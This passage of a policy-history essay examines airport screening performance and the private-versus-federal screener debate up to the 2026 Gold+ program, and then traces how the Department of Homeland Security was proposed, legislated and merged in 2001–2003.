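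| Several airports, 2015 | Not specified | 70 | 96% |
| Several airports, 2017 | Not specified | No figure | About 80% |

The tests in the table differ too much to establish that screeners got much worse, even though the results worsen from top to bottom. A tester who knows the procedures and looks for their weak points will get more through than one who puts a gun in a bag. The 2015 result does show that, 13 years after federalization, a well-informed tester could get past the checkpoints almost every time. The apparent improvement by 2017 could reflect better screening or different tests.

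Ervin advised against reading San Francisco's 20 per cent as a success for private screeners, though the gap with Los Angeles is probably too large to be chance. His office had found no appreciable difference between private and federal airports, and a former Covenant employee had alleged that screeners in San Francisco got advance warning of tests. Investigators from the inspector general's office later substantiated the claim.

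They also found that TSA employees, including managers, had tipped off federal screeners in Jackson, Mississippi. In April 2006 a TSA email alerted security directors around the country to covert testing. People who had seen the results told Ervin that screeners did dismally anyway.

### Performance and cost at the opt-out airports

Few airports used the opt-out after it opened in November 2004. By December 2012, 29 airports had applied and 16 were taking part, according to GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012). Twenty of about 440 commercial airports were taking part in 2026.

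The TSA decides on airports' applications to use private screeners, and it loses its own screening staff at any airport it approves. GAO found that in 2011 the TSA refused six airports because they had not shown that private screening would bring the agency a "clear and substantial advantage". This test was stricter than the 2001 Act's requirement of equal security.

The TSA also made the first cost comparison. In 2007 it paid a consulting firm $442,521 to compare airports with private and federal screeners, and in February 2008 it reported that private screening cost more. According to SecurityInfoWatch, GAO found that the TSA had left out workers' compensation, liability insurance and some retirement costs for federal screeners, as well as the corporate income tax that private companies pay. These omissions all made federal screening look cheaper. FEDweek reported that GAO also asked for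 statistical tests of the performance differences and said the study was too weak to base decisions on.

There was still little performance data. GAO found in March 2006 that DHS had still not approved the measures for judging contractors, more than three years after the pilot program began. By 2012 GAO could compare private screeners with the averages for airports of similar size, and they did better on some measures and worse on others. Defense Daily reported that they beat the average in about half the cases on threat image projection, the software test that the FAA had developed. This is roughly what one would expect if the employer made no difference.

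### Pay, supervision and the TSA's double role

Defenders of federalization point to better pay, more training and lower turnover, which should have fixed the weaknesses GAO had found in the old system. The pilot program could not test this idea because private and federal screeners had the same pay and training. Ervin's repeated tests are more relevant because pay, training and employer had all changed between the first and second rounds. If his account is right, these changes together produced no large gain within two years.

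Others argue that rules and supervision matter more than who employs the screener. In *What to know about TSA Gold+* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026), Jeff Price, an aviation security expert at Metropolitan State University of Denver, says the old system's main problem was "a policy failure". The causes that Ervin's auditors identified fit this view, because a private company and a federal agency can both neglect refresher training. A 2004 GAO survey also fits, because headquarters was constraining both federal and pilot airports. Of the TSA security directors at federal airports, 78 per cent wanted much more say in how many screeners they had, as did all five at the pilot airports.

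Critics also object that the TSA regulates its own work. It writes the screening rules, employs most of the screeners, tests them and decides which results to keep secret. The FAA could fine an airline whose screeners missed a gun, but the TSA cannot usefully fine itself. It also has an obvious reason to prefer tests that its staff will pass. The 2006 email, the 2008 cost study and the refusals of 2011 are what one would expect from an agency in that position, though none of them proves bad faith.

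Separating the regulation of screening from its operation would not have been enough, however. Before 2001 the FAA regulated screening without running it, and it still took years to write a standard for screening companies. Private screeners in San Francisco were also warned before tests, so a contractor can be as keen to pass as an agency. The TSA did have outside critics, since GAO and the inspector general ran their own tests and told Congress how badly screeners had done.

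Most of Europe separates regulation from screening. Governments set the rules and inspect, while airports or public authorities hire the screening companies. More than 80 per cent of Europe's commercial airports use private screening, according to figures from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that Ramirez Uribe quotes. GAO's *U.S. Security Screeners Must Improve Performance at Airport Checkpoints* (2001), a version of its earlier comparison with five countries, lists aptitude, qualifications, pay and training as influences on detection, so separating the roles would not by itself explain a European lead in detection. Governments generally keep current detection rates secret, so the comparison is hard to update.

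### Proposals to privatize screening again

In March 2025, Republican senators Mike Lee of Utah and Tommy Tuberville of Alabama introduced a bill to abolish the TSA within three years and move to private screening. The bill would create an oversight office in the FAA, which oversaw private screening before the attacks.

The Trump administration's budget for 2027 is less drastic. Gizmodo's *Trump Wants to Start Privatizing TSA in Latest Budget Proposal* quotes its statement that it "begins the privatization of TSA's airport screeners." The budget would do this by making small airports join the existing opt-out program. The screeners' union says private screening would then cover 220 airports. The TSA would cut more than 4,000 posts and expects to save $52 million, or at most $13,000 per post.

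The administration argues that airports already in the program "have demonstrated savings", according to *White House Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, a notice from AAAE, an association of airport executives. BearingPoint had found no significant difference in cost, and the TSA had once reported higher costs at airports in the program.

On 15 May 2026 the TSA announced a voluntary program called Gold+. In the existing program the TSA provides the scanners, but under Gold+ contractors would also buy and maintain them. Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines joined in July, and Tampa aims to switch in May 2027, according to CBS News' *Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines airports join new TSA privatized security initiative* (2026). Supporters expect airports to get new technology faster, since federal purchasing is slow. Auditors concluded in 2005 that better detection might need better machines,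 which gives that argument some support.

Everett Kelley, the president of the screeners' union, told a House hearing in May that contract workers would earn less and that private vendors would control the most sensitive technology in aviation security (NPR, 2026, *TSA's new 'Gold+' program looks to increase private security screening at airports*). Whether contract workers would earn less depends on whether Congress keeps the rule that contractors must match federal pay and whether the TSA enforces it. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey said that contractors "answer to the bottom line" (Cudahy, 2026, *3 airports to join new 'TSA Gold+' program*).

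Some critics, including Wimbish (2026) in *TSA Privatization Returns Airport Security to a Dangerous Past*, go further and describe the plan as a return to the system before September 11. Price disagrees, because the TSA would still set the standards and the airlines would not choose the cheapest bidder. But the TSA has not explained in detail how it will check that Gold+ contractors meet those standards. If an airport changes its screeners' employer and its scanners on the same day, nobody will know which caused any change in detection.

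A lapse in federal funding earlier that year had given the supporters a stronger argument. Most TSA screeners went 44 days without pay, until 30 March 2026. Passengers waited as long as three hours at airports such as Atlanta and Houston, according to *Efficiency versus security in the transportation security agency (TSA's) public-private partnership program*. Contractors could keep paying their screeners, and the contractor-staffed airports in San Francisco and Kansas City largely avoided long queues. Atlanta's city leaders later voted to explore joining the program.

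The lapse did not affect every federal airport equally, though. The head of Dallas Fort Worth, which has federal screeners, told the House that his airport had no long lines. Congress could also protect the checkpoints by guaranteeing screeners' pay during a shutdown, without changing their employer. Nor does the length of the queues measure how well screeners detect weapons. Because a three-hour line is obvious and a missed weapon usually goes unnoticed, an argument about screening easily becomes an argument about waiting times.

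### What a new agency would have to measure

An agency that wants to know whether it has improved on the old system has to start testing before it takes over. It needs to repeat a fixed set of tests, with the same objects hidden in the same ways, before, during and after the change. It should report a separate detection rate for each kind of object, so that a change in the mix of objects isn't mistaken for progress. It should also add tests for new threats, but keep them in a second set and report those results separately.

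The agency also needs enough tests. Suppose the old workforce misses 50 per cent of objects and the new one misses 40 per cent. Testers would need about 390 attempts against each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the new workforce missed 45 per cent instead, they would need nearly 1,600 attempts against each group. The TSA's 98 tests at the pilot airports were too few to reliably detect even the larger difference.

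A gradual changeover allows a fair comparison between the old and new workforces at little extra cost. In late October 2002, more than half of the airports were still waiting for their federal screeners. The TSA's covert testers, who had been at work since 9 September, could have carried the same objects through both groups of airports in the same weeks. If the TSA had drawn lots to decide the order of conversion among airports of similar size, the two groups would have been comparable. Later pilot programs could have varied one thing at a time, such as pay, refresher training, equipment or employer.

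Someone outside the agency should run the tests and keep the dates secret from everyone who works at the checkpoints. The testers would also have to record false alarms, since screeners who search every bag will find more weapons but may bring an airport to a halt. Cost comparisons should include pensions, insurance and taxes from the start.

Secrecy is the hardest part, because a published miss rate could help an attacker. The agency could give Congress the full figures and publish only an index, with the first round of tests set at 100. The index would carry some risk, because anyone who learned the original rate could work out the later ones. But the public would know whether detection was improving without waiting for a leak.

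## Coordinating from the White House, then legislating a department

The TSA took over one job from private companies. The government already did most other work against terrorism inside the United States, but dozens of agencies with other duties shared it. The Customs Service, part of the Treasury, inspected goods at the border, while the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), part of the Justice Department, inspected people. The number of agencies involved was unclear. Tom Ridge, whom President Bush chose to coordinate them, spoke of "46-plus" in October 2001. In his proposal the following June, Bush put the number at more than 100 organizations.

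Bush began by coordinating these agencies from the White House. Eight months later he asked Congress to merge many of them into a department with about 170,000 employees.

### Coordinating or merging

A coordinator leaves each agency in its own department, with its own budget and chain of command, and tries to get them to follow one plan. He can start within weeks and deal with every agency, including the military and the intelligence services. But the agencies can ignore him unless the president steps in.

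A merger puts the agencies under one secretary who can give them orders. Ridge later used computers as an example. If Customs, the INS, the Coast Guard and the TSA all have different systems, a secretary can choose one for all of them, while a coordinator has to negotiate. But a merger on this scale needs a law, disrupts the agencies' work, and gives the secretary no more authority than a coordinator would have over agencies left out of it.

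Someone in the White House therefore still has to coordinate after a merger. Charles Wise, a professor of public affairs at Indiana University, warned in early 2002 that the head of a large department could not also do that job well, because other departments would suspect him of favoring his own.

According to the 9/11 Commission, Vice President Cheney had decided by 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks, to recommend a White House coordinator, at least as a first step, instead of the harder task of building a department.

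### Ridge's office

Bush created the Office of Homeland Security on 8 October 2001 by executive order, which does not need a vote in Congress. Ridge, a former congressman and governor of Pennsylvania, was to write a national strategy against terrorism and coordinate the agencies that would carry it out. The same order set up a Homeland Security Council of senior officials, chaired by the president. The Congressional Research Service later reviewed the office's history and could not tell from the order how Ridge's job related to the council's.

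Ridge started with about a dozen assistants and $25.5 million from an emergency fund. By mid-December he planned to have a staff of 186, including 170 on loan from other agencies. The borrowed staff knew how their agencies worked, but they probably found it awkward to challenge the plans of agencies they would eventually return to.

Ridge had little power over agencies' budgets. He could review them and tell the White House budget office what he thought the agencies needed, but nobody had to follow his advice. By contrast, the White House drug policy director could formally reject an agency's drug-control budget as inadequate and block the agency from moving more than $5 million between programs. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that Ridge had tried to change any agency's budget, but Paul Light, a scholar of government at the Brookings Institution think tank, told a Senate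 panel in April 2002 that Ridge had been quite successful in shaping them. Both could be right if Ridge worked by persuasion; he was in close contact with Mitchell Daniels, the budget director.

Ridge was most effective on small, urgent problems that somebody brought to him. He kept a Coast Guard cutter in New York harbor at the governor's request. After anthrax letters had killed several people, he found money for the Postal Service to buy machines that irradiate mail. He also helped Michigan's governor keep National Guard troops at the Canadian border, where they were speeding up customs checks.

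Ridge did much worse when he wanted an agency to give something up. In late December his aides proposed a single agency to manage the border. Opponents included five cabinet departments, and the plan failed. He later told the Washington Post that only he had liked the idea, according to Light (2007) in *The Homeland Security Hash*.

Other officials also left Ridge out of decisions. The Pentagon stopped its air patrols over New York City without consulting him, and an aide to the defense secretary said the Pentagon told Ridge's office only about decisions, not recommendations. In April 2002 the attorney general, acting on his own, announced a possible threat to banks. Ridge had said in October 2001 that he could see any intelligence he wanted, but by January he was not attending the most complete of the president's daily intelligence briefings.

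A White House coordinator can have more power than this. In May 1943 President Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization under James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice. Byrnes could settle disputes between agencies and issue binding directives to them. He kept a small staff and stayed out of the agencies' routine work, and people in Washington soon regarded him as second only to the president on domestic matters. Herman Somers, who worked there for 16 months and later wrote its history, judged it a success. He thought such an office should have no more than about 25 people, all of them senior, plus clerks.

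Bush's order told Ridge to "coordinate" and "work with" agencies but gave him no power to direct them, so the government could have tried a stronger coordinator before a merger. The wartime example is limited evidence for this, though, because Somers was judging an office he had helped to run, and agencies may defer to a coordinator more readily in a world war. Congress was also uneasy about Byrnes's power, and in 1944 it put his office into law and required Senate confirmation of its director.

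### Whether Ridge would testify

Ridge had a similar problem with Congress. Cabinet secretaries regularly testify before congressional committees, but by custom a president's personal advisers do not, so that they can advise him in confidence. Ridge was formally an adviser, but the public and much of Congress saw him as the official in charge of domestic security.

Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Ted Stevens, its senior Republican, asked Ridge to testify about spending. Ridge turned down an informal invitation and then formal requests on 15 March and 4 April 2002. Ernest Istook, an Oklahoma Republican whose House subcommittee funded the White House, also wanted him to testify. When he refused, the subcommittee threatened that funding. Ridge offered to meet informally with members instead, but that did not settle the dispute.

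Both sides had a reasonable case. The White House argued that future presidents would also need advisers whom Congress could not summon. Istook objected that Bush had given Ridge major responsibilities by executive order and then exempted him from answering for them. Someone who only advises the president can fairly claim confidentiality, but that claim is harder to justify for someone expected to run a national program and asking Congress to pay for it.

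The refusal also hurt Ridge within the government. He needed allies in Congress to overcome the departments' resistance, and in May a New York Times editorial blamed some of his defeats on his failure to find any.

### Earlier proposals for a department

The idea of merging agencies was older than the attacks. In February 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission, a panel on national security led by two former senators, recommended a National Homeland Security Agency. In March Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, introduced a House bill to build one from Customs, the Border Patrol, several infrastructure offices and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disasters. The House held hearings but took no further action, according to the Department of Homeland Security's documentary history. On 11 October 2001 Senators Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, and Arlen Specter, a Republican,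 proposed a cabinet department that would also include the Coast Guard. On 2 May 2002 Lieberman and Thornberry introduced a fuller version in both chambers. It would also have created a White House office for combating terrorism, whose head would need Senate confirmation, so Congress could have questioned both the department and the White House coordinator.

### Drafting the plan in secret

The administration resisted these bills until the spring. On 11 April 2002 Daniels told Lieberman's committee that the president might eventually want a department. On 23 April a secret group began to draft a plan for one. According to the Congressional Research Service, its principal members were Daniels, Ridge, White House chief of staff Andrew Card and White House counsel Alberto Gonzales. The group had the plan ready in 44 days.

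Five less senior aides, who called themselves the G-5, did much of the design. Light's account of their work relies heavily on interviews that some of them gave the Washington Post in 2005, when the department was already in trouble and they had reason to explain themselves. Bruce Lawlor, one of the five, said they had been told that everything was on the table. They started with the eight agencies in Lieberman's bill and went through the government's organization manual looking for more. Cheney asked them to do more about bioterrorism.

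Some choices were casual. Richard Falkenrath, another of the five, wanted a research laboratory and phoned a friend to ask which one would fit. The friend suggested Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, and Falkenrath put it on the list.

The group worked in secret because it expected the agencies to defend their territory. This fear was reasonable, since the departments had defeated Ridge's border plan in December. But secrecy also kept out people who knew how the agencies worked. When Falkenrath first met congressional staff, he found that each of them had thought of something the group had missed.

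The drafters left out a policy planning staff and a chief intelligence officer, both of which the department turned out to need and did not get until 2005. Most cabinet departments have a policy planning staff to look at long-term questions across the whole organization. A few trusted outsiders might have caught such gaps without leaking the plan, so the group could probably have avoided some of them and still kept its work secret.

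Bush announced the plan on television on the evening of 6 June. The same day, Coleen Rowley, an FBI agent from Minneapolis, testified to the Senate that her superiors had blocked a search of Zacarias Moussaoui's laptop. Moussaoui had paid cash for time on a Boeing 747 simulator less than a month before the attacks. Light thinks the White House timed its announcement to push her testimony off the front pages. Ridge denied that the timing was connected to the recent disclosures about the FBI and CIA. Speaking as an unnamed senior official at the White House's *Department of Homeland Security Press Briefing* (2002), he said, "we're making the announcement now because we're done with our work."

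### Which agencies moved

The table uses the budget and staff estimates in the president's proposal, *The Department of Homeland Security* (Bush, 2002).

| Part of the department | Main agencies and where they came from | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border and transportation security | Coast Guard and TSA (Transportation), INS (Justice), Customs (Treasury) | $23.8 billion | 156,169 |
| Emergency preparedness and response | FEMA (independent) | $8.4 billion | 5,300 |
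| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear countermeasures | Biodefense research (Health and Human Services), Livermore (Energy) | $3.6 billion | 598 |
| Secret Service | Treasury | $1.2 billion | 6,111 |
| Information analysis and infrastructure protection | Small offices from the FBI, Commerce, Defense and elsewhere | $0.4 billion | 976 |

The administration's case for combining agencies was strongest at the border. When a ship arrived, Customs had authority over the goods, the INS over the people, the Coast Guard over the ship while it was at sea, and the Agriculture Department over some of the cargo. If the Coast Guard found a suspicious person or container at sea, it relied on the INS or Customs to act, and the agencies did not always share information quickly. The administration conceded in its proposal that the Coast Guard could already act as an agent for the others. The main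 problem was therefore how the agencies worked together, more than their legal authority, but a common boss could help with that too.

The case for FEMA rested on its experience working with states and cities, which had to apply to five or six agencies for money to prepare for attacks. The proposal also described the confusing rules on potassium iodide, a drug that helps prevent thyroid cancer after exposure to radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible for distributing it within ten miles of a nuclear power plant, FEMA was responsible farther away, and the Energy Department was responsible near nuclear weapons sites. Health and Human Services controlled the national stockpile of medicines. A single department could remove these boundaries, but a much smaller law could have done so too.

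The administration moved the TSA because border and transportation security overlap at international airports and seaports. The version of Lieberman's bill that his committee first approved in May did not include the TSA. The agency was six months old and had yet to hire almost all its screeners when the White House added it to the merger.

Other choices are harder to explain. The G-5 considered but left out the National Guard, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the FAA. It included the Secret Service, which protects the president and investigates counterfeiting, and the Federal Protective Service, which guards government buildings. Neither the White House nor Lieberman had a definition of "homeland security" that could settle such questions. GAO warned in June 2002 that without a definition, agencies could not make consistent decisions about organization and budgets.

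The White House published a definition on 16 July in the national strategy that Ridge's office had written. Congress left that definition out of the law. In October, Ridge had said he would write the strategy first and then recommend any changes in structure, but Bush proposed the structure almost six weeks before he released the strategy.

### Why the FBI and CIA stayed outside

One of the main arguments for the department was that no single office combined everything the government knew about threats inside the country. The new department would do this, but it would not collect intelligence itself. Ridge said it would be "a customer" of the FBI and CIA.

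The administration said each agency had a distinct job. The FBI would remain the lead agency for investigating and preventing terrorism, and the CIA would continue to gather and analyze intelligence overseas. Both were already reforming how they handled information. When a reporter asked why the CIA's counterterrorism center, which included FBI staff, could not do the analysis, Ridge answered that "you can never have too many eyes".

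These are decent reasons to leave spying and criminal investigation where they were. Moving the FBI would also have split the Justice Department and made the merger far harder to pass. But they do not explain how the department would get the information it needed. Ridge said the law would require agencies to share it. Such a duty is hard for the recipient to enforce, because it often cannot know what it has not received.

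The budget and staffing also suggest that analysis was not a priority. The division responsible for it had about 1 per cent of the department's budget. Of its 976 employees, 795 came from an FBI center that protected infrastructure, and the rest came from offices that dealt with computer security, communications and infrastructure. None came from a unit whose main job was to analyze intelligence about terrorists, so the department would have to build that capability almost from nothing.

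Some in Congress and the press objected at once that the worst failures before September 11 had been in intelligence, so a reorganization that left the FBI and CIA almost untouched addressed the wrong problem. The 9/11 Commission's later findings on watchlists and warnings support this argument. In 2005 the Washington Post, as quoted by OODA Loop, concluded that the department had been "set up to fail", partly because it lacked the powers of the FBI, CIA and Pentagon.

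### Warnings from Brookings and others

Four days after Bush's announcement, Anne Laurent wrote in Government Executive that the hastily written plan was "almost certainly doomed to fail" and that Congress was almost certain to pass it. The magazine's *Failure Foretold* (2005) reprinted her prediction beside the Post's verdict.

Ivo Daalder and colleagues at the Brookings Institution published the first comprehensive critique on 15 July 2002. They accepted some mergers but thought the plan "merges too many different activities into a single department". They wanted Congress to leave research and development for later and to reorganize its own committees, since 88 committees and subcommittees had some authority over homeland security. Ridge had said it was up to Congress whether to change that.

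Brookings had made a similar argument half a century earlier. In 1949 it advised against combining health, education and welfare in one department, because no secretary could master such different subjects in the few years most secretaries serve. Congress approved that department in 1953 with about 34,000 employees, a fifth as many as Bush proposed for Homeland Security. Its secretaries had small staffs and unclear authority over its parts, and interest groups took advantage of this. Abraham Ribicoff, who ran it until 1962, complained that it was too large and diverse to manage, and as a senator he supported bills to break it up.

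The administration preferred to compare its proposed department to the Defense Department. President Truman had asked Congress to unify the armed forces in December 1945, and the administration treated the result as proof that a new kind of threat calls for a new structure. But it also noted in its proposal that Congress had passed the main law in 1947 and had to amend it in 1949 and 1958. This history supports a merger better as a long-term project than as a quick answer to a threat.

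### From 6 June to the election

Bush sent Congress his bill on 18 June. House leaders let the ordinary committees study it for about three weeks and then gave it to a special committee led by Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader.

Several committees tried to keep agencies in the departments they already oversaw. The Transportation Committee wanted to leave the Coast Guard and FEMA out of the new department and to move the TSA only when it was fully organized. Armed Services wanted to keep Livermore and most of the Coast Guard where they were, while Ways and Means, which writes tax law, wanted to keep customs revenue collection at the Treasury. The committees were protecting their own authority, but some of their objections were reasonable. The TSA, for example, was trying to hire tens of thousands of screeners, so it was a bad time to move it to another department.

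Armey's committee ignored most of this advice, but it agreed to leave the INS's administrative work in the Justice Department. It also reduced the share of money that the new secretary could move between accounts, from 5 per cent to 2. The House passed the bill on 26 July by 295 votes to 132, after rejecting an amendment to keep FEMA independent.

The Senate, which Democrats narrowly controlled, took up the bill on 3 September. By then Lieberman had rewritten his own version to include most of the agencies that Bush wanted, so the two sides no longer disagreed much about the merger itself. Byrd still objected to it, and proposed settling the department's contents step by step so that Congress could examine each transfer. The Senate rejected his proposal 70 to 28.

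The deadlock was over employees' rights. Bush wanted the secretary and the government's personnel office to be able to write new rules on pay, hiring and discipline, and the secretary would eventually decide whether workers kept their union rights. He argued that managers had to be able to move people quickly in an emergency. Lieberman's bill kept the normal civil service protections and collective bargaining. Congress had already given the TSA the kind of freedom over its screeners that Bush wanted, but the new department would include tens of thousands of people who had held the ordinary protections for years.

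Ben Nelson, a Nebraska Democrat, offered a compromise in late September. Bush had already endorsed an amendment by Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican, and said that "anything less than that is a bill I cannot accept". Ending debate in the Senate usually takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, so a minority can keep it going. By 26 September the Senate had failed four times to end debate on Lieberman's version, and on 1 October it also failed to end debate on Gramm's. The Senate then set the bill aside until after the elections on 5 November.

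### The election and the final votes

Republicans made the delay a campaign issue. The best-known case was in Georgia, where Saxby Chambliss, a Republican congressman, challenged Senator Max Cleland, a Democrat who had lost three limbs in Vietnam. Cleland opposed Bush's terms on union rights and ran advertisements showing how often he had voted with the president. Bush visited the state several times to support Chambliss, who won. *The Department of Homeland Security* (Maltzman and Adams, 2003) points out that Chambliss had been a leading critic of Bush's decision to keep Ridge's office in the White House.

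One race cannot show how much the issue mattered, because Bush was popular for other reasons. But Republicans won control of both chambers for the session starting in January. Democrats could still hold up the bill until then, but they would have even less influence over it afterward.

Armey introduced a new version with most of the personnel powers Bush wanted, and the House passed it on 13 November by 299 votes to 121. The same day, the Senate set aside Lieberman's version by only 50 votes to 47. The outgoing Senate was still almost evenly divided, so the election mattered mainly because it changed what Democrats could expect if they held out. The Senate passed the bill on 19 November by 90 votes to 9. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002, 172 days after he proposed the department.

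Congress had passed the 2001 Act in less than half the time. In both cases most members agreed early on the main step, and a dispute over employees caused much of the delay. The unions lost the dispute over the new department's employees, whereas in 2001 their allies had at least won federal jobs for the screeners.

### Why the president changed his mind

Bush resisted creating a department for months, then proposed one much larger than Lieberman had. A good explanation has to account for both his change of position and the size of the department he proposed.

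The simplest explanation for the department, that Ridge's office did not work, accounts for only part of its design. Existing departments had blocked Ridge's border plan, and in February 2002 he complained publicly that nobody was in charge of the border. This explains why Bush wanted to merge the border agencies and why he had the merger plan drafted in secret. But the Pentagon and the attorney general had also acted without Ridge, and the intelligence agencies had left him out of discussions. Bush left all of them outside the department. He also did not ask for a stronger White House office. In July the House rejected an amendment to give Ridge's office a basis in law, and in September the Senate removed Lieberman's version of such an office from its bill.

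The political scientists Maltzman and Adams argue that Congress forced the change. In their account, Bush had put Ridge in the White House to keep him out of Congress's reach, and Congress responded by making the office ineffective. In late 2001 Byrd added $15 billion to Bush's emergency spending requests, half for the military and half for FEMA's work in New York. Members encouraged agencies to resist Ridge, and in May 2002 a House committee cut $400 million from a TSA request. Bush concluded that the office's independence was hurting him more than it helped and accepted a department, but on his own terms.

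Istook, Thornberry and Chambliss were all Republicans, so the fight did not simply follow party lines. Public opinion was also an unlikely cause, because Bush's approval rating stayed between 74 and 82 per cent throughout the dispute. Maltzman and Adams also see a precedent in the space program. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellites in 1957, President Eisenhower put an adviser in charge of space policy. Within a year he proposed a new agency, NASA, and Congress soon required it to get its funds reauthorized every year.

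Some of the evidence doesn't fit their sequence. The House committee cut the TSA's funding in May, when the secret group had already been at work for more than two weeks, and Lieberman's committee approved his bill later still, on 22 May. These events may have encouraged Bush to go public, but they cannot have started the drafting. The quarrel over testimony and Lieberman's hearing on 11 April came early enough to have done so, but Bush could have settled that quarrel with a much smaller step, by letting Ridge testify or by accepting Lieberman's smaller department.

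Light adds a partisan motive that helps explain the size of the president's bill. With elections coming in November, the White House did not want Senate Democrats to claim the issue as their own. The president would have looked like a follower if he had simply adopted Lieberman's bill, so he needed a bigger one.

Another explanation is that the merger gave the president more control, though Customs, the INS, the Coast Guard and FEMA already answered to him. Perrow, in *The Disaster after 9/11*, even classes the department as the option that gave control to Congress rather than the White House. Bush gained control mostly through the terms of the bill. According to Maltzman and Adams, his version limited what the department had to disclose to the public and gave him more power over its staff, while Lieberman's bill required regular reports to Congress. Bush was willing to risk the whole bill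 over the personnel rules. But his desire for control explains the terms he wanted better than it explains why he chose so many agencies.

### The argument of "Crisis Bureaucracy"

Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast offer the most ambitious explanation in *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006). They agree that Bush did not want to be on the losing side of a major issue, but they think he was motivated more by how a huge merger would advance his administration's domestic policies, even if it did nothing for security.

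Their argument depends on what they call legacy mandates, the older duties that agencies brought with them. The Coast Guard, for example, rescued sailors and enforced environmental rules, and the INS handled citizenship applications. Bush moved these agencies into a department whose main purpose was to stop terrorism, gave them new security duties, and promised that the merger would not require extra money. The agencies would therefore have to take resources for the new duties from their older work.

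A president who wanted less regulation could get some of it by giving an agency more security work without more resources, while arguing only about security. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Coast Guard has 100 days of ship time and spends 20 on port security and 80 on rescue, fisheries and pollution. If it has to spend 40 days on port security and gets no extra ships, its other work falls to 60 days, a cut of a quarter. Congress would not have had to vote to repeal any environmental law.

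Cohen and colleagues add a theory of why a crisis makes this possible. Interest groups normally defend the agencies they depend on, and senior members of Congress defend their committees' authority over those agencies. After a shock such as September 11, the public is watching and wants action, so both groups find it harder to resist change. Politicians can then use a security bill to change policy in other areas. Because members of Congress and the president have different aims, the law they negotiate may not be designed to serve its official purpose well. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the merger weakened even some work plainly relevant to security.

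They give three main pieces of evidence:

- **Size.** The administration pressed for the largest possible department, although some of its own aides had identified risks to security in doing so.
- **Awareness.** Legislators and agency employees understood at the time that the merger threatened the older duties.
- **Odd choices.** The authors say that the promise of no new money, and the White House's willingness to consider including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FAA, make little sense unless it wanted to affect the older duties.

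The second point is well supported. The proposal had a section on functions unrelated to terrorism, and Ridge acknowledged them before a Senate committee on 20 June without much concern. According to Cuéllar in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, a bipartisan group of legislators tried and failed to keep the Coast Guard out of the department to protect its environmental and safety work. This shows that people foresaw the effect, but not that the White House wanted it.

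The other two points have more ordinary explanations. A promise of no new money made the plan easier to sell to Republicans, whom Cheney had earlier warned against a "big government" approach. The administration also claimed that the plan would save money by removing duplication, although the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House bill would cost about $3 billion over five years. The G-5's members seem to have considered almost every agency they could think of. They chose a nuclear laboratory in a single phone call, which suggests that they were not carrying out a careful scheme against regulation.

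The White House left both the FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission out of the new department, which suggests that weakening regulators was not a main goal. The commission is the stronger evidence because it is an independent regulator, so moving it into a cabinet department would have increased the president's control over it. The FAA already belonged to one.

The budget also complicates the argument. In February 2002, before the drafting began, Bush had asked for $37.7 billion for homeland security in 2003, up from $19.5 billion the year before. The merger brought no money beyond that request, but the agencies' budgets were not completely frozen as they took on new duties. Whether their older work would suffer depended on how much of the increase each agency got and what happened in later years.

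Cohen and colleagues leave historians to decide how far Bush and his advisers consciously planned to weaken the older duties. Their account of the effect is more convincing than their account of the motive, because an agency with more security work and too little extra money will neglect something, whatever the president intended. The department's size probably owes more to the race with Senate Democrats, and to five aides who were told to think big, than to any such plan.

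Cuéllar later studied the Federal Security Agency, for which presidents used the word "security" for the opposite purpose. Roosevelt created the agency in 1939. It ran health, education and welfare programs, and in 1953 it became the department that Ribicoff found unmanageable. *'Securing' the Nation* (Cuéllar, 2009) argues that administrations of that period used the vagueness of "security" to build support for social programs and regulation, and that this history does not fit theories in which politicians deliberately design agencies to fail. A merger in the name of security can therefore strengthen an agency's other work or leave it underfunded, depending on who controls the budget afterwards.

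## Merging twenty-two agencies into one department

President Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002 and sent Congress a timetable for carrying it out the same day. The department would come into being on 24 January 2003, and most of its agencies would join on 1 March, which gave them 96 days to prepare.

The agencies kept working through the move, but the department had much more trouble creating what only a merger could provide. More than 23 years later, it still doesn't have a single personnel system, a single office to analyze threats or a single set of accounts.

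### The transfer

According to the Department of Homeland Security's documentary history, Bush set up a transition office inside the White House budget office in June 2002, before Congress had approved the new department. Tom Ridge directed the office, and its staff came from the agencies that expected to move. Ridge became the first secretary on 24 January 2003. Six days later Bush submitted a new plan for the border, which regrouped much of the staff of the Customs Service and the INS by where they worked. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) got the inspectors at ports of entry, the Border Patrol, and the Agriculture Department's border inspectors. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) got the staff who enforced immigration and customs law inside the country, and the guards of some federal buildings.

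The merger was most thorough at the border, where three kinds of inspector from three departments now worked for one bureau. Agencies such as the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and FEMA moved into the new department unchanged.

The new department had an estimated 170,000 employees and a budget of almost $40 billion. It also inherited 17 unions, 77 bargaining units, 7 payroll systems and 80 personnel systems, according to figures a senator gave during the final debate.

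The department had five directorates under the secretary, while the Coast Guard and the Secret Service reported to him directly. Michael Chertoff, who succeeded Ridge in February 2005, had 18 teams review the whole structure and announced a reorganization that July.

| Directorate in March 2003 | Main contents | After the 2005 reorganization |
|---|---|---|
| Border and Transportation Security | CBP, ICE, TSA | Abolished, with its agencies reporting to the secretary |
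| Emergency Preparedness and Response | FEMA | Split between FEMA and a new preparedness directorate |
| Information Analysis and Infrastructure Protection | Intelligence and infrastructure offices | Split into its two halves |
| Science and Technology | Research offices | Kept |
| Management | Budget, personnel, purchasing | Kept |

Three of the five directorates lasted about two and a half years. A headquarters staff that Ridge set up in January 2004 to help the agencies work together lasted 21 months.

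### GAO's warning

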